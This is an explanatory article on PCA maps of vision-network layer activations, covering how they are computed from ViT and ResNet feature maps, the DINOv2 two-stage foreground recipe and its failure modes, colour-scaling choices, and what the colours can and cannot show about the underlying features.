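# PCA maps of layer activations: how they are made, what they show, and when they mislead

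## What is a PCA map of a layer's activations, and why do researchers draw one?

A PCA map is a colour picture of the activations in one layer of a neural network that processes images. Activations are the numbers a layer outputs for a given input. In most vision networks they form a grid laid over the image, with a vector (a long list of numbers) at each position. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method, reduces each vector to three numbers, which set the amounts of red, green and blue at that position. Positions with similar vectors therefore tend to have similar colours. Researchers draw PCA maps to get a quick look at what a layer represents and to compare layers and networks.

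### From an image to a grid of vectors

A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of learned weights, across the image. Each filter produces one number at each position, so a layer with 512 filters produces a stack of 512 grids of numbers, called the layer's feature map. Each grid is a channel, and the numbers at one position across all the channels form the vector for that position. The next layer applies its own filters to this stack. The network also skips or merges positions, so the grid shrinks with depth while the number of channels usually grows. Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* that the deepest grid of a ResNet, a common family of convolutional networks, is 32 times smaller than the input in each dimension. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 positions, and in the 50-layer version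 each position has 2,048 channels.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches. A linear projection turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The sum is called a patch token. An extra token, the class token, doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information about the whole image. All tokens then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, self-attention updates every token with a weighted mix of information from all the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. No layer merges or drops patches, so the grid stays the same size throughout. To get a layer's feature map, an analyst sets the class token aside and puts the patch tokens back in their places on the grid.

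The models in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) divide a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patch tokens (14 by 14) if each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, or 784 if each patch is 8 by 8. Each token has 384 channels in the small model and 768 in the base model.

A PCA map of a transformer layer can show any of several sets of vectors. In self-attention, the layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, which it uses to compute the weighted mix. All three are vectors on the same grid as the tokens, and several early transformer maps show the keys. Two maps labelled with the same layer of the same model can therefore show different quantities.

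Showing each channel as a separate grey picture would take 768 pictures per layer for the base model, or 9,216 across its 12 layers, for a single photograph. A reader might still miss a property such as "this patch lies on the dog", because it can sit in a combination of many channels without standing out in any one of them. Researchers therefore need to combine channels before drawing the map.

### Principal component analysis in words

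Karl Pearson introduced PCA in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed it independently in the 1930s and named it. When researchers apply PCA to a feature map, they treat the vector at each position as a point in a space with one axis per channel. For example, the 196 patch tokens of a photograph might form a cloud of 196 points in 768 dimensions. The cloud usually stretches further in some directions than in others, because many channels rise and fall together.

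The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, as measured by variance. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Projecting a point onto a component gives the point's score, which is how far it lies from the centre of the cloud along that direction.

A made-up case with two channels and four patches shows the whole idea. Two patches lie on grass and two on a dog.

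| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Score on first component | Score on second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, left | 1 | 2 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| Grass, right | 2 | 1 | −2.8 | +0.7 |
| Dog, head | 5 | 6 | +2.8 | −0.7 |
| Dog, back | 6 | 5 | +2.8 | +0.7 |

The four points form two pairs at opposite ends of a diagonal. The first component runs along this diagonal, where both channels increase together, and its scores separate dog from grass. The second component runs perpendicular to it and captures the smaller difference within each pair. The first component accounts for 94 percent of the variance here, so keeping only that score for each patch would lose little information.

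Real feature maps have hundreds of directions instead of two, and a PCA map keeps three of them, which may hold a large or small share of the variance. Ordinary PCA doesn't use the layout of the image or any information about which patches show dog or grass, so it would give the same components if the patches were shuffled. The picture gets its shape only when the analyst puts each patch's scores back in its place on the grid.

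### What a finished map looks like

The usual recipe turns a photograph of a dog into a tiny map with one pixel per patch. In *Visualizing ViT Patch Features with PCA*, a tutorial from Lightly, a company that makes training software for vision models, a 768-by-768-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives a 48-by-48 grid. Software then enlarges the map smoothly to the size of the photograph. In a good case, the dog appears in one group of colours and the background in another, with a fairly sharp outline between them. The map's colours don't directly depend on the real colour of the fur.

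The best-known examples come from *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), a report on a family of vision transformers that Meta trained without labels. The team first ran PCA on the patch vectors and discarded every patch with a negative score on the first component, which left roughly the main object of each image. They then ran a second PCA on the remaining patches of three images of the same category, and coloured each patch by its scores on the first three components. In the resulting maps, the animals appear on an empty background, divided into coloured regions that roughly follow parts of the body. Matching parts have matching colours in all three images, even where pose or drawing style differs, although nobody had trained the model to find body parts. The background is empty because the first step discarded its patches, and the matching colours depend on running one PCA on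 all three images together.

Researchers also use other layouts. Amir and colleagues show the first component in its own panel and map the second, third and fourth to red, green and blue. In their deep layers, the first component mostly separates foreground from background, so their colour panels largely omit that contrast. Lightly's tutorial colours all the patches by their first three components, which can include it.

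### How the practice spread

Bakken, Kvam and colleagues gave an early example of the technique for convolutional networks in *Principal Feature Visualisation in Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2020. They collected the vectors from the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a standard image classifier, over a batch of images and mapped the first three principal components to red, green and blue. They also weighted the enlarged picture by the strength of activation in earlier layers, which dims the background. Most later authors omit this step. They claimed to be the first, "to our knowledge", only in projecting this kind of information back to the image in one pass.

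Bakken and colleagues wanted a diagnostic tool. In one application, they looked at photographs of English springer spaniels that VGG16 had misclassified, one of them as a goose. All the misclassified photographs showed dogs in water. By comparing the colours with those of correctly classified images, they concluded that the water had most likely hidden the dogs' distinguishing features. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two photographs, and they did not test it, for instance by covering the same parts of a dog on land.

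In their other application, they used the maps to make a prediction and then tested it. From maps of 20 photographs, one per class of the Pascal VOC dataset, and a second batch of animals only, they expected that a classifier built on VGG16's features would rarely confuse cats with dogs, would confuse cows, horses and sheep more often, and would do poorly on chairs, dining tables and sofas. After they retrained the final layer, the classifier recognised 95 percent of cats, 91 percent of dogs, and 82 to 86 percent of cows, horses and sheep, but only 73 percent of chairs, 54 percent of dining tables and 73 percent of sofas. The maps therefore gave some information about how well a classifier could recognise each class from the features. But they matched the results only loosely, since potted plants had also shown a weak response in the maps, and the classifier recognised 82 percent of them,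 the same share as for horses.

The maps became more detailed with transformers because the grid no longer shrank. Amir and colleagues fed 18 animal photographs to each of four networks, two transformers and two ResNets. One network of each type had learned from image labels, and the other from DINO, a method without labels in which a student network learns to match a slowly changing teacher network on different crops of the same image. For the transformers, they mapped the keys. In *Splicing ViT Features for Semantic Appearance Transfer*, Tumanyan, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2022) replaced each key with the list of its similarities to all the other keys, then applied PCA. Their maps don't show a zebra's stripes, but they do separate a polar bear's legs from its body, although the two have the same texture. Because these maps show relations between activations, they aren't directly comparable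 with maps of the keys.

The original DINO paper, by Caron and colleagues, contains no PCA map, although tutorials sometimes credit it with making the technique popular. Lightly, for example, describes the technique as "popularized by DINO". The paper's famous pictures instead show self-attention, meaning how much weight the class token gives to each patch in the last layer. This is a single number per patch for each attention head (one of several parallel attention computations in a layer). The paper's numerical evidence about object outlines also comes from the attention weights. Masks cut from them overlapped with the true objects at 45.9 on a 100-point scale for DINO, against 27.3 for a model trained with labels. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the method, likewise presents the attention maps as the demonstration that DINO's features contain the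 layout of a scene.

The DINO paper uses PCA in its last appendix. It averages the vectors of each ImageNet class, reduces each average to 30 numbers with PCA, and then uses t-SNE, a method for arranging points on a plane, to draw a chart with one point per class and no image grid. Crediting DINO with PCA maps makes sense if "DINO" means the family of models, since Amir and colleagues drew their maps from DINO's features and the DINOv2 report has PCA maps in its opening figure. But attention maps and PCA maps show different things, so evidence about one does not apply to the other.

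PCA maps were routine by 2025. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) includes "PCA maps" in its opening figure, both of ordinary photographs and of an aerial image, where the colours separate roads, houses and greenery. Engineers also use PCA on the same features to save memory. *AlignPose* (2025), a method for estimating the position and orientation of objects, shortens vectors of 1,024 numbers to 256 before computing with them. Results that hold with 256 components don't show that three would be enough.

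### What the maps are for

PCA maps appeal to researchers largely because they need no labels and take seconds to make, whereas a proper evaluation needs annotated data and computing time. The company Lightly recommends them as a first check for these reasons, and adds that they can reveal faults in a model's local features even when its classification score is good. Lightly uses such maps to present its own small models, so it has an interest in recommending them, but it also says that they do not replace measurement.

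Researchers mostly put the maps to work in comparisons, of three kinds:

- **Between layers of one network.** Amir and colleagues saw that vectors in the early layers of a transformer group mainly by position in the image, while those in deep layers separate the animal from its surroundings. In the ResNets, early layers showed edges and textures instead.
- **Between checkpoints,** the saved states of one model at different points in its training. Siméoni and colleagues report that in long runs of models with more than about 300 million parameters the local features get worse after an early stage. They saw this on maps of the similarity between one patch and all others, so it is not itself a finding from PCA maps. It does show why someone would want to look at a model repeatedly during training, and Lightly suggests PCA maps for inspecting new checkpoints.
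- **Between models.** The supplement to *Splicing ViT Features for Semantic Appearance Transfer* sets pictures from a transformer trained with labels beside those from DINO and calls the former noisier. Lightly's tutorial lines up DINOv3, DINOv2 and a third model, EUPE, on one photograph.

All three depend on inferring similarities or differences in activations from those visible in two maps. The central question is therefore when a visible similarity or difference between two maps reflects one between the networks. Bakken and colleagues' pictures show that it does not always do so. When they processed six photographs of cats and dogs together, the colours separated dogs, cats and background. When they processed one of the photographs alone, the colours separated features such as ears and nose. The network and the photograph were the same, so the change came from the other images in the batch.

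## How is a PCA map computed, step by step?

PCA takes its directions from whichever vectors the analyst supplies, which is why the photograph that Bakken and colleagues processed twice changed colour. Lightly's code for the calculation is only a few lines long, and most published maps follow much the same steps. Analysts differ mainly in which vectors they use, how they scale them and how they turn scores into colours. These choices can visibly change the picture even though the network stays the same.

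### From a feature map to three score maps

The feature map of one image has H rows and W columns of positions, with C channels at each position. The analyst puts each position in its own row, which gives a matrix X with N = HW rows and C columns. Each row is an observation (the vector at one position), and each column is a variable (one channel). For example, Lightly's 48-by-48 grid gives 2,304 observations of 768 variables.

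The remaining steps are:

1. Subtract from each column its mean over all N positions, so that every channel averages zero. From here on, X means this centred matrix.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ. The columns of V, each of length one, are the principal components. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, from largest to smallest.
3. Multiply X by the first three columns of V. The result, Z = XV₃, has N rows and three columns of scores.
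4. Put each row of Z back in its place on the H × W grid. This gives three score maps.
5. Rescale each score map to run from 0 to 1, for example with z′ = (z − min) / (max − min).
6. Use the three maps as the red, green and blue of a small picture, and enlarge it to the size of the image.

Without centring, the first direction would usually point from zero towards the average vector, so it would mostly describe what all positions have in common instead of the differences the map should show.

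*P3CA* (Jamzad, Srikanthan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the decomposition gives the directions of greatest variance. For a direction w of length one, the scores Xw have variance wᵀΣw, where Σ = XᵀX / (N − 1) is the covariance matrix of the channels. This variance is largest when w is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue. The three perpendicular directions that together capture the most variance are the top three eigenvectors, which are the first three columns of V. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.pca_lowrank*, the function in Lightly's code, the variance along component k is sₖ² / (N − 1), where sₖ is the kth singular value. Component k's share of the variance is therefore sₖ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

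The term "principal component" is used in two ways. *Independent Principal Component Analysis for biologically meaningful dimension reduction*, for example, uses it for the scores and calls the direction the "loading vector". Here, a principal component is the direction. The scores are the same whether the software computes them as XV or as US, as *Flow‐directed PCA for monitoring networks* notes.

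Centring removes one degree of freedom, so PCA on N positions gives at most N − 1 components with any variance. The 7-by-7 grid at the end of a ResNet has 2,048 channels but only 49 positions, so it has at most 48 such components.

Software also doesn't always compute the decomposition exactly. PyTorch describes the result of its function as a "nearly optimal approximation", and scikit-learn's commonly used *PCA* uses either an exact or a randomised method, depending on the shape of the data and the number of components. The difference is usually too small to see, but it can become visible if two components have almost the same variance, because a slight numerical change can then rotate both directions and alter the colours.

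### An example with four positions

Take a 2-by-2 grid with three channels. The channel means are 5, 2 and 4.

| Position | Vector | After centring | Scores on components 1, 2, 3 | Colour after min–max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, top left | (8, 3, 4) | (3, 1, 0) | 3, 1, 0 | yellow (red 1, green 1) |
| b, top right | (8, 1, 4) | (3, −1, 0) | 3, −1, 0 | red (red 1, green 0) |
| c, bottom left | (2, 3, 4) | (−3, 1, 0) | −3, 1, 0 | green (red 0, green 1) |
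| d, bottom right | (2, 1, 4) | (−3, −1, 0) | −3, −1, 0 | black (red 0, green 0) |

In this simple example, each component coincides with one channel. Component 1 separates the top row from the bottom row, and component 2 separates the left column from the right. The squared scores on the three components add up to 36, 4 and 0, so the singular values are the square roots, 6, 2 and 0. Component 1 accounts for 90 percent of the variance, component 2 for 10 percent, and component 3 for none.

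Min–max scaling hides this imbalance in the picture because it stretches both score maps over the full range from 0 to 1. Vectors a and b are 2 apart, while a and c are 6 apart, but the two differences now look about the same size because a and b differ by the whole range of green, and a and c by the whole range of red.

Component 3's scores are all zero, so the scaling formula divides zero by zero. On a computer, the scores may come out as tiny rounding errors, which the formula would stretch over the full range of blue. A viewer would see a blue pattern that doesn't reflect any variation in the features. Lightly's code prevents division by zero by adding 0.00000001 to the denominator. This doesn't fully prevent the stretching, because the code uses single-precision numbers, whose rounding errors can exceed 0.00000001 for features of ordinary size.

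In real networks, the first three components may hold little of a layer's variance. In *Neural View Synthesis and Matching for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Learning of 3D Pose* (2021), they account for only about 14.5 percent. A third component with exactly zero variance is rare.

### Which vectors go in

Besides choosing between tokens and keys, an analyst working with the end of a transformer has to decide whether to take the tokens before or after the final normalisation. For each token, this operation subtracts the mean of its channels and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each channel by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. The offset doesn't affect a PCA map because centring removes it. The other steps do affect the map. Tokens with very large values shrink to the same scale as the rest, and the learned factors give some channels more weight in the variance than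 others.

Pacheco's *DINOv2 Features Visualization* and *DINOv2 PCA visualization code* are both public reimplementations of the DINOv2 pictures, but the first takes the tokens before the final normalisation and the second takes them after it. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023), which matches points between 3D shapes, uses DINOv2's keys instead.

Analysts may also rescale each position's vector before PCA, for example by dividing it by its length. This removes differences in overall strength between positions and keeps only differences in direction, which helps if a few patches have much longer vectors than the others and would otherwise dominate the variance. It also changes how the channels relate to each other. In the 2-by-2 example, the third channel equals 4 everywhere and so contributes nothing to the map, but after division by length it ranges from 0.42 at a to 0.87 at d and does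 contribute.

The other way is to divide each channel by its standard deviation over all positions. *Dimension reduction techniques for the integrative analysis of multi-omics data*, a review for biologists, presents PCA this way, whereas scikit-learn centres the channels but doesn't scale them. Scaling makes sense for measurements in different units, because otherwise a change from metres to millimetres would change the result, but the channels of a network layer have no units. PCA alone can't show whether a channel with a large spread matters more to the following layers or simply has large numbers.

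In the example, the first two channels have standard deviations of 3 and 1, and the constant third channel has to be left out. After division, the four points form a square and each component carries 50 percent of the variance, so the data no longer determine the directions of the components. Software might return directions along the sides of the square, which give the colours in the table, or along its diagonals. With the diagonals, component 1 would separate a from d and give b and c the same middle value.

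Papers don't always specify which operation they use. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) otherwise describes its maps carefully, but for this step it states only that the features are normalised, which could mean either operation.

### From scores to colours

Min–max scaling lets a single extreme patch set the colour range. If all patches but one score between −10 and 10 on a component, and the last one scores 90, the ordinary patches occupy only a fifth of the range and most of the picture looks flat. Many authors, Lightly among them, therefore clip the scores. They map the 1st percentile to 0 and the 99th to 1, and set everything below or above those limits to 0 or 1 respectively.

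On Lightly's grid of 2,304 patches, clipping sets the scores of about 23 patches at each end of each component to the limit at that end, so those patches can no longer be told apart on that component. Clipping does much less on small grids than users may expect. With 49 positions, one percent is less than one position, so the software interpolates. The upper limit then falls about halfway between the largest and second-largest scores, so an extreme position still sets much of the range.

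Percentile clipping also doesn't correct the imbalance between components, because each component still gets its own range. To make the colours reflect the real proportions, an analyst has to scale all three score maps by the same number. In the 2-by-2 example, mapping −3 to 0 and 3 to 1 for every component gives a and b green values of 0.67 and 0.33, while a and c keep red values of 1 and 0. The colour differences then have the same one-to-three ratio as the distances. The empty third component becomes a uniform 0.5 in blue instead of amplified noise. In a real map, however, components 2 and 3 may be so faint that a viewer misses patterns in them.

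TorchIO, a software library for medical images, has settings for both approaches. Whitening divides each component's scores by their own standard deviation, so that all components have equal spread. The other setting divides all scores by the standard deviation of the first component, which preserves the components' proportions. Both are on by default, but the second setting then has practically no effect because whitening has already made the spreads equal. A user who wants true proportions has to turn whitening off. The library then maps scores from −2.3 to 2.3 onto the colour range and clips the rest. About 98 percent of normally distributed values fall inside this range, not 99 percent as a comment in the code states.

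Without whitening, TorchIO's settings would make a and b differ by 0.14 in green, and a and c by 0.43 in red. Whitening would make both differences 0.43. *vividRGB* (2026), a paper on detecting visual cues in photographs, centres the features but deliberately does not whiten them.

PCA also doesn't determine a component's sign or the colour assigned to it. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues tried the possible combinations and published the one they found "visually most compelling". For some of its pictures, *vividRGB* replaces the components themselves. It keeps 16 of them and rotates the axes within this 16-dimensional space using varimax, which looks for axes that each depend strongly on only a few of the original variables. The rotation preserves all distances within the 16 dimensions, but the first three rotated axes are no longer the three with the greatest variance, so they show a different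 three-dimensional projection of the same data.

Equal steps in red, green and blue values also don't look equally large to people. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) assign the three components to the lightness, chroma (strength of colour) and hue of the LCh colour space, then convert the result to RGB. They chose LCh partly for aesthetic reasons and partly because smooth changes in its values look smooth to a viewer. They also blend the features with a blurred copy before PCA, so their maps differ from ordinary ones in more than palette.

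LCh can also mislead. Hue is an angle, so if the scores fill the whole circle, the highest and lowest get the same hue. Hue is also hard to see where chroma is low, so one component can hide another. Showing each component in its own panel avoids mixing colours. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) shows a three-colour map beside eight panels, one per component, each on a scale from blue to red. The panels take more space, but a reader can see which component a pattern comes from, and the display isn't limited to three components.

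The last step, enlargement, adds colours that no position has. It usually uses bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between grid positions with weighted averages of the nearest four. In the example, this would put orange between yellow a and red b, and a dull olive at the centre of the picture. Interpolation alone can make outlines look finer than a patch. Enlarging the feature vectors before projecting them onto the same components would give the same scores, because both operations only take weighted sums. The enlarged map therefore contains no more information than the small one. Drawing each patch as a plain square would show the real resolution.

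### Leaving out the first component

When component 1 mainly separates the object from the background, one colour is spent on a contrast the viewer can already see in the photograph. *Jolia* (2026), a study of models for CT scans, discards component 1 as "heavily linked to the background" and maps components 2, 3 and 4 to red, green and blue. In the maps of its own models, organs such as the heart and liver then stand out from one another.

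In the 2-by-2 example, the same step would discard 90 percent of the variance. Positions a and c would become identical, although they are three times as far apart as a and b. Whether this matters depends on what component 1 represents in the particular image. It is linked to the background in typical images, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this.

Discarding a component leaves the background patches in the matrix, so components 2 to 4 still describe variation over the whole image, including differences within the background. To use all three colours for the object, an analyst has to remove the background patches and compute new components.

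### The two-stage recipe of DINOv2

Oquab and colleagues discard the patches with negative scores on component 1. They then stack the remaining patches from their three images into a new matrix, subtract that matrix's channel means, and compute a second set of components.

The second fit can produce a very different map. In the 2-by-2 grid, the threshold keeps a and b and removes c and d. The two remaining vectors differ only in the second channel, a direction that carried 10 percent of the variance in the first fit and carries all of it in the second. Similarly, the contrast between a dog's head and legs may be too small to appear among the first components of a whole photograph, yet become the first component once the grass is removed.

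With this joint fit, matching parts get matching colours only if the network represents them similarly. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) applied the method to X-ray, CT and MRI scans and also found that colours corresponded to the same body parts across images. The paper rightly calls this an easier test than natural photographs, because scans of the same kind vary less.

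Oquab and colleagues write that their foreground/background detector "performs very well", and their pictures support this for photographs with one clear main object. But the threshold depends on several conditions, and simple arithmetic shows how it can fail.

Centring makes the average score zero. Suppose a share p of the patches lies on the object, and the average object and background patches are a distance D apart along component 1. The object patches then score (1 − p)D on average and the background patches −pD. If the object fills half the image and D is 10, the averages are 5 and −5, and a threshold at zero lies midway between them. If it fills a tenth, the averages are 9 and −1, so a background patch that scores just over 1 unit above its average is counted as part of the object. If the object fills most of the image, object patches are instead miscounted as background.

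A small object may also fail to determine component 1. The contrast between object and background contributes a variance of p(1 − p)D². With D at 10, this is 25 for an object that fills half the image but only 9 for one that fills a tenth. If the rest of the second image is half sky and half ground, and these two are 8 units apart in a direction unrelated to the object, they contribute a variance of 0.9 × 4², or 14.4. Because this is more than 9, component 1 separates sky from ground, and the threshold keeps one of them as the "object". Even a photograph of only grass yields a foreground, because the scores average zero and so some must be positive unless all patches are identical.

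Scenes with several kinds of object are also difficult, because one direction may not separate all of them from everything else. *PCA Object Recognition*, a small software project, reports that the DINOv2 threshold was unreliable on such images. This is one programmer's experience, without measurements, but it is consistent with that explanation.

The sign of component 1 is arbitrary, because if v is a principal component, −v is an equally valid one. The positive scores may therefore belong to the background. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* checks which half of the patches agrees with the attention mask of the last layer and keeps that half. Pacheco's program instead has a checkbox for objects larger than the background, which lets the user swap the two halves. The checkbox's label is accurate only if the smaller region always has the higher scores, which PCA does not guarantee. In practice,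 the user looks at the picture and tries the other setting if it seems wrong.

Reimplementations also put the threshold in different places:

- **Zero on the centred scores,** as in DINOv2. The cut lies at the average patch and moves with the size of the object.
- **The median,** in *Oh-A-DINO* (2025), a study of how such models represent the attributes of objects. Half of the pooled patches end up on each side whatever the images contain. If objects fill a tenth of the area, at least four fifths of the patches in the "foreground" are background.
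- **0.6 after min–max scaling,** the default in Pacheco's program and the value in *DINOv2 PCA visualization code*, whose author chose it by trial on photographs of dogs. For the small object above, with scores of about −1 and 9, the cut falls at 5 and separates the two groups well. But one extreme patch with a score of 29 would move it to 17, and the whole object would disappear except for that patch.

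The second fit uses only the patches that pass the threshold, so an error in the first stage also affects the colours. If a strip of grass remains around a dog, it adds variance, and one of the three new components may encode the contrast between dog and grass.

Jamzad and colleagues avoid the threshold by letting the user draw a region. Their program computes the channel scaling and the three components from the patches inside that region, then applies them to the whole image. On a photograph of puppies, components from the whole image separated the animals from the background but mixed up the parts of the face. Components from a region around an ear, the muzzle or the face separated the parts better. They also captured 8 to 14 times as much variance inside the region as the whole-image components did. An increase is expected because PCA maximises variance in the region it is fitted to,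 and the scaling also uses the spread of each channel there.

Their test on tissue images is more informative. They fitted the components to patches from marked regions of one slide of bowel tissue and kept them fixed. They then trained a simple linear classifier on the three scores of patches from nine patients, testing it each time on a patient left out of the training. With features from the pathology model GigaPath, components from the whole slide gave a balanced accuracy of 69 percent for recognising adenocarcinoma, a cancer, and components from a suitable region gave 86 percent. For smooth muscle, accuracy rose from 49 percent, about the level of guessing, to 84 percent. The region that worked for the cancer gave only 48 percent for muscle. The features were the same throughout, so the tissue that could be recognised from the three scores depended on which patches were used to fit the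 components.

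## What does a colour in a PCA map mean, and what does the map leave out?

The tissue test by Jamzad and colleagues shows that three components can leave out information that the features contain. Two patches can therefore have nearly the same colour in a PCA map even if the network represents them very differently. A clear difference in scores is better evidence about the features, because projection onto principal components can shrink the distance between two vectors but can't increase it.

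### What equal and unequal colours prove

Let x and y be the feature vectors at two positions, and let Δz₁, Δz₂ and Δz₃ be the differences between their scores on the three displayed components. The components have length one and are at right angles to each other, so Pythagoras' theorem gives:

‖x − y‖² = (Δz₁)² + (Δz₂)² + (Δz₃)² + r²

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two vectors, and r is the length of the part of x − y that is perpendicular to all three components. A PCA map doesn't show r. Since r² can't be negative, the vectors are at least as far apart as their scores.

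Suppose the three scores of two patches differ by 3, 4 and 0. The scores are then 5 apart, so the feature vectors are at least 5 apart. They would be 13 apart if they also differed by 12 across the directions the map leaves out, and the patches would have the same colours. A gap in scores therefore proves that the features differ and sets a minimum for how much. If all three scores are equal, we know only that the vectors agree along three directions out of several hundred, and the distance between them can be zero or very large.

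If the analyst rescaled the vectors before PCA, these statements apply to the rescaled vectors, which may no longer differ in length.

Colours are harder to read than scores because most recipes rescale each component separately. Suppose red shows component 1, with scores from −30 to 30, and blue shows component 3, with scores from −1 to 1. After min–max scaling, two patches at opposite ends of the blue range are only 2 units apart on component 3, while two patches whose red values differ by 0.1, which is hard to see, are 6 units apart on component 1. The pair with the more obvious colour difference may therefore be more similar. A reader can convert colours back into distances only if the author gives the range of each component.

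Clipping is less of a problem for this purpose, because it can only make the gap between two scores look smaller than it is.

Some recipes also turn equal differences in the features into unequal differences in colour. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026), a paper on a modified form of attention, divides each component's scores by their standard deviation, doubles the result and passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A patch with an average score gets a colour value of 0.50. Patches one, two and three standard deviations above the average get 0.88, 0.98 and nearly 1.00, so the first step is easy to see and the last is practically invisible. This method prevents a single extreme patch from leaving the others with nearly the same colour, but it also hides differences among the highest and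 lowest scores.

In a map with unknown scaling, a visible colour difference between two patches means that their scores differ, but not necessarily by much. In the 2-by-2 example, where the third component had no variance, the difference could even be a rounding error.

### How much the three components omit

Explained variance equals the average squared distance between pairs of positions measured with the three scores, divided by the same average measured with the full vectors. This is because, for any N points, whether full vectors or scores, the squared distances between all pairs add up to N times the sum of the squared distances from their centre.

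In the study of 3D pose, three components held about 14.5 percent of the variance, so a map of them would omit about 85.5 percent of the average squared distance between positions. The typical distance between two positions' scores (the square root of the average squared distance) would be about 38 percent of the typical distance between their full vectors.

A map with a high explained variance can still miss an important contrast, because explained variance is an average over all pairs of patches. For example, a map might hold 90 percent of the variance while an object that covers 1 percent of the image differs from everything else only along the fourth component. The object contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance, as before, so its distance D from everything else could be more than twice the typical distance between two patches and its contribution would still fit within the missing 10 percent.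 The object could therefore be among the most distinctive things in the features and not appear in the map.

*vividRGB* clusters DINOv3's features using different numbers of PCA components, for 50 photographs of ecological subjects such as grassland, coral reefs and fungal networks. The clustering method sorts image positions into groups and chooses the number of groups, up to 12. It chose 12 for 92 percent of the photographs with 16 components, but for only 42 percent with three. Part of this change may come from the method's penalty for extra groups, which also depends on the number of components, so the figures don't directly measure lost information.

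The same paper has a small test in which the number of dimensions changes the conclusion. It encodes small, enlarged crops of a photograph one at a time with the image encoder of SAM3, a segmentation model from Meta, and then scores how well the boundaries between clusters follow visible edges, from 0 to 1. With clustering on 16 components, crops a tenth as wide as the image's short side scored 0.442 and crops half that size scored 0.474. With clustering on only three rotated axes, the scores were 0.532 and 0.528, so the smaller crops no longer had an advantage. These are averages over five photographs, and the difference in the second pair is tiny. Clusters from the three axes also followed the edges better than clusters from all 16 components, so leaving out dimensions doesn't make every result worse, but a finding from three dimensions may not hold for the whole feature vector.

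### Finding omitted contrasts by fitting to a region

Jamzad and colleagues defined a contrast gain to measure how much their method, position-prompted PCA (P3CA), improves on components fitted to the whole image. For the patches in a region, they added up the variances of the scores on the three components fitted to that region. They then divided this by the same sum for components fitted to the whole image, so a gain of 1 means no change.

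For DINOv3's features of the puppy photograph, the exact gains were 8.39 for the ear, 11.26 for the muzzle and nose, and 13.56 for the face. For the slide of bowel tissue, the gains for the two regions were 2.48 and 2.24 with GigaPath, and 2.31 and 2.01 with a second pathology model, H0-mini.

These figures are weak evidence that the method finds something new, because P3CA fits both the components and the scaling to the region where it measures the gain. The scaling alone can inflate the gain. Suppose every channel has a standard deviation of 3 over the whole image but only 1 inside the region. Whole-image scaling divides each channel by 3, while regional scaling leaves it unchanged. Even if both methods then used the same three directions, the regional scores would spread three times as widely and the contrast gain would be 9. The gains for the puppies are about this large, so they could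 come largely from the scaling.

The classification test is stronger evidence because it shows whether the three scores help to recognise tissue in other patients. The classifier, linear discriminant analysis, gives the same predictions if all scores are multiplied by the same number, so a wider spread alone can't improve its accuracy. The table also includes results for H0-mini. It shows balanced accuracy for the nine patients as a percentage, and guessing between two classes would give 50%.

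| Tissue and model | Components from the whole slide | Components from the matching region |
|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma, GigaPath | 69.07 | 85.71 |
| Adenocarcinoma, H0-mini | 59.01 | 85.41 |
| Smooth muscle, GigaPath | 49.19 | 84.04 |
| Smooth muscle, H0-mini | 53.63 | 79.50 |

All four improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.01 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results). With only nine pairs, a p-value this low is possible only if nearly all patients improved. But the results varied a good deal between patients. For smooth muscle, the reported spread was about 15 percentage points with GigaPath and 12 with H0-mini.

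With H0-mini too, components from the region that worked for adenocarcinoma were only about as accurate as guessing for smooth muscle. Choosing the region therefore supplied some of the knowledge that usually comes from labels, and the test doesn't show that users who don't know which region to choose would find the same distinctions.

Jamzad and colleagues also applied the method to a sample of glioblastoma, a brain tumour, using gene activity at each position as the channels instead of a neural network's activations. Components fitted to a region around the tumour showed a boundary between malignant cells and their surroundings more clearly than components fitted to the whole sample. They had an independent map of cell types for comparison, but they used only one sample and judged the result by eye.

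The P3CA paper describes the method as a tool for exploration that can't validate a model on its own. Its output depends on the region the user selects, and a projection that brings out one region can compress the differences elsewhere. The method is linear, so three components may miss curved relationships in the feature space. Larger studies would also be needed to find out how stable the maps are, how much they vary between users, and whether the structure they show is related to clinical performance.

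### Colours are coordinates

A colour in a PCA map gives a patch's position along three axes, which depend on the data. *vividRGB* states that "Colors are feature coordinates, not biological classes". If a dog is purple, its patches have high scores on the components mapped to red and blue and low scores on the one mapped to green. Purple doesn't stand for "dog", because the same colour may appear on a roof or the sky in another map whose components were computed separately.

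The axes can change even within one photograph. *DINO-Tok* (2025), a paper on using DINO features to turn images into compact codes, ran PCA on different crops of the same image. The most influential channel changed from number 755 to 616 in a crop dominated by an eye, and to 219 in a crop of a finger. The paper attributes the changes to what each crop shows, though the example covers only one image.

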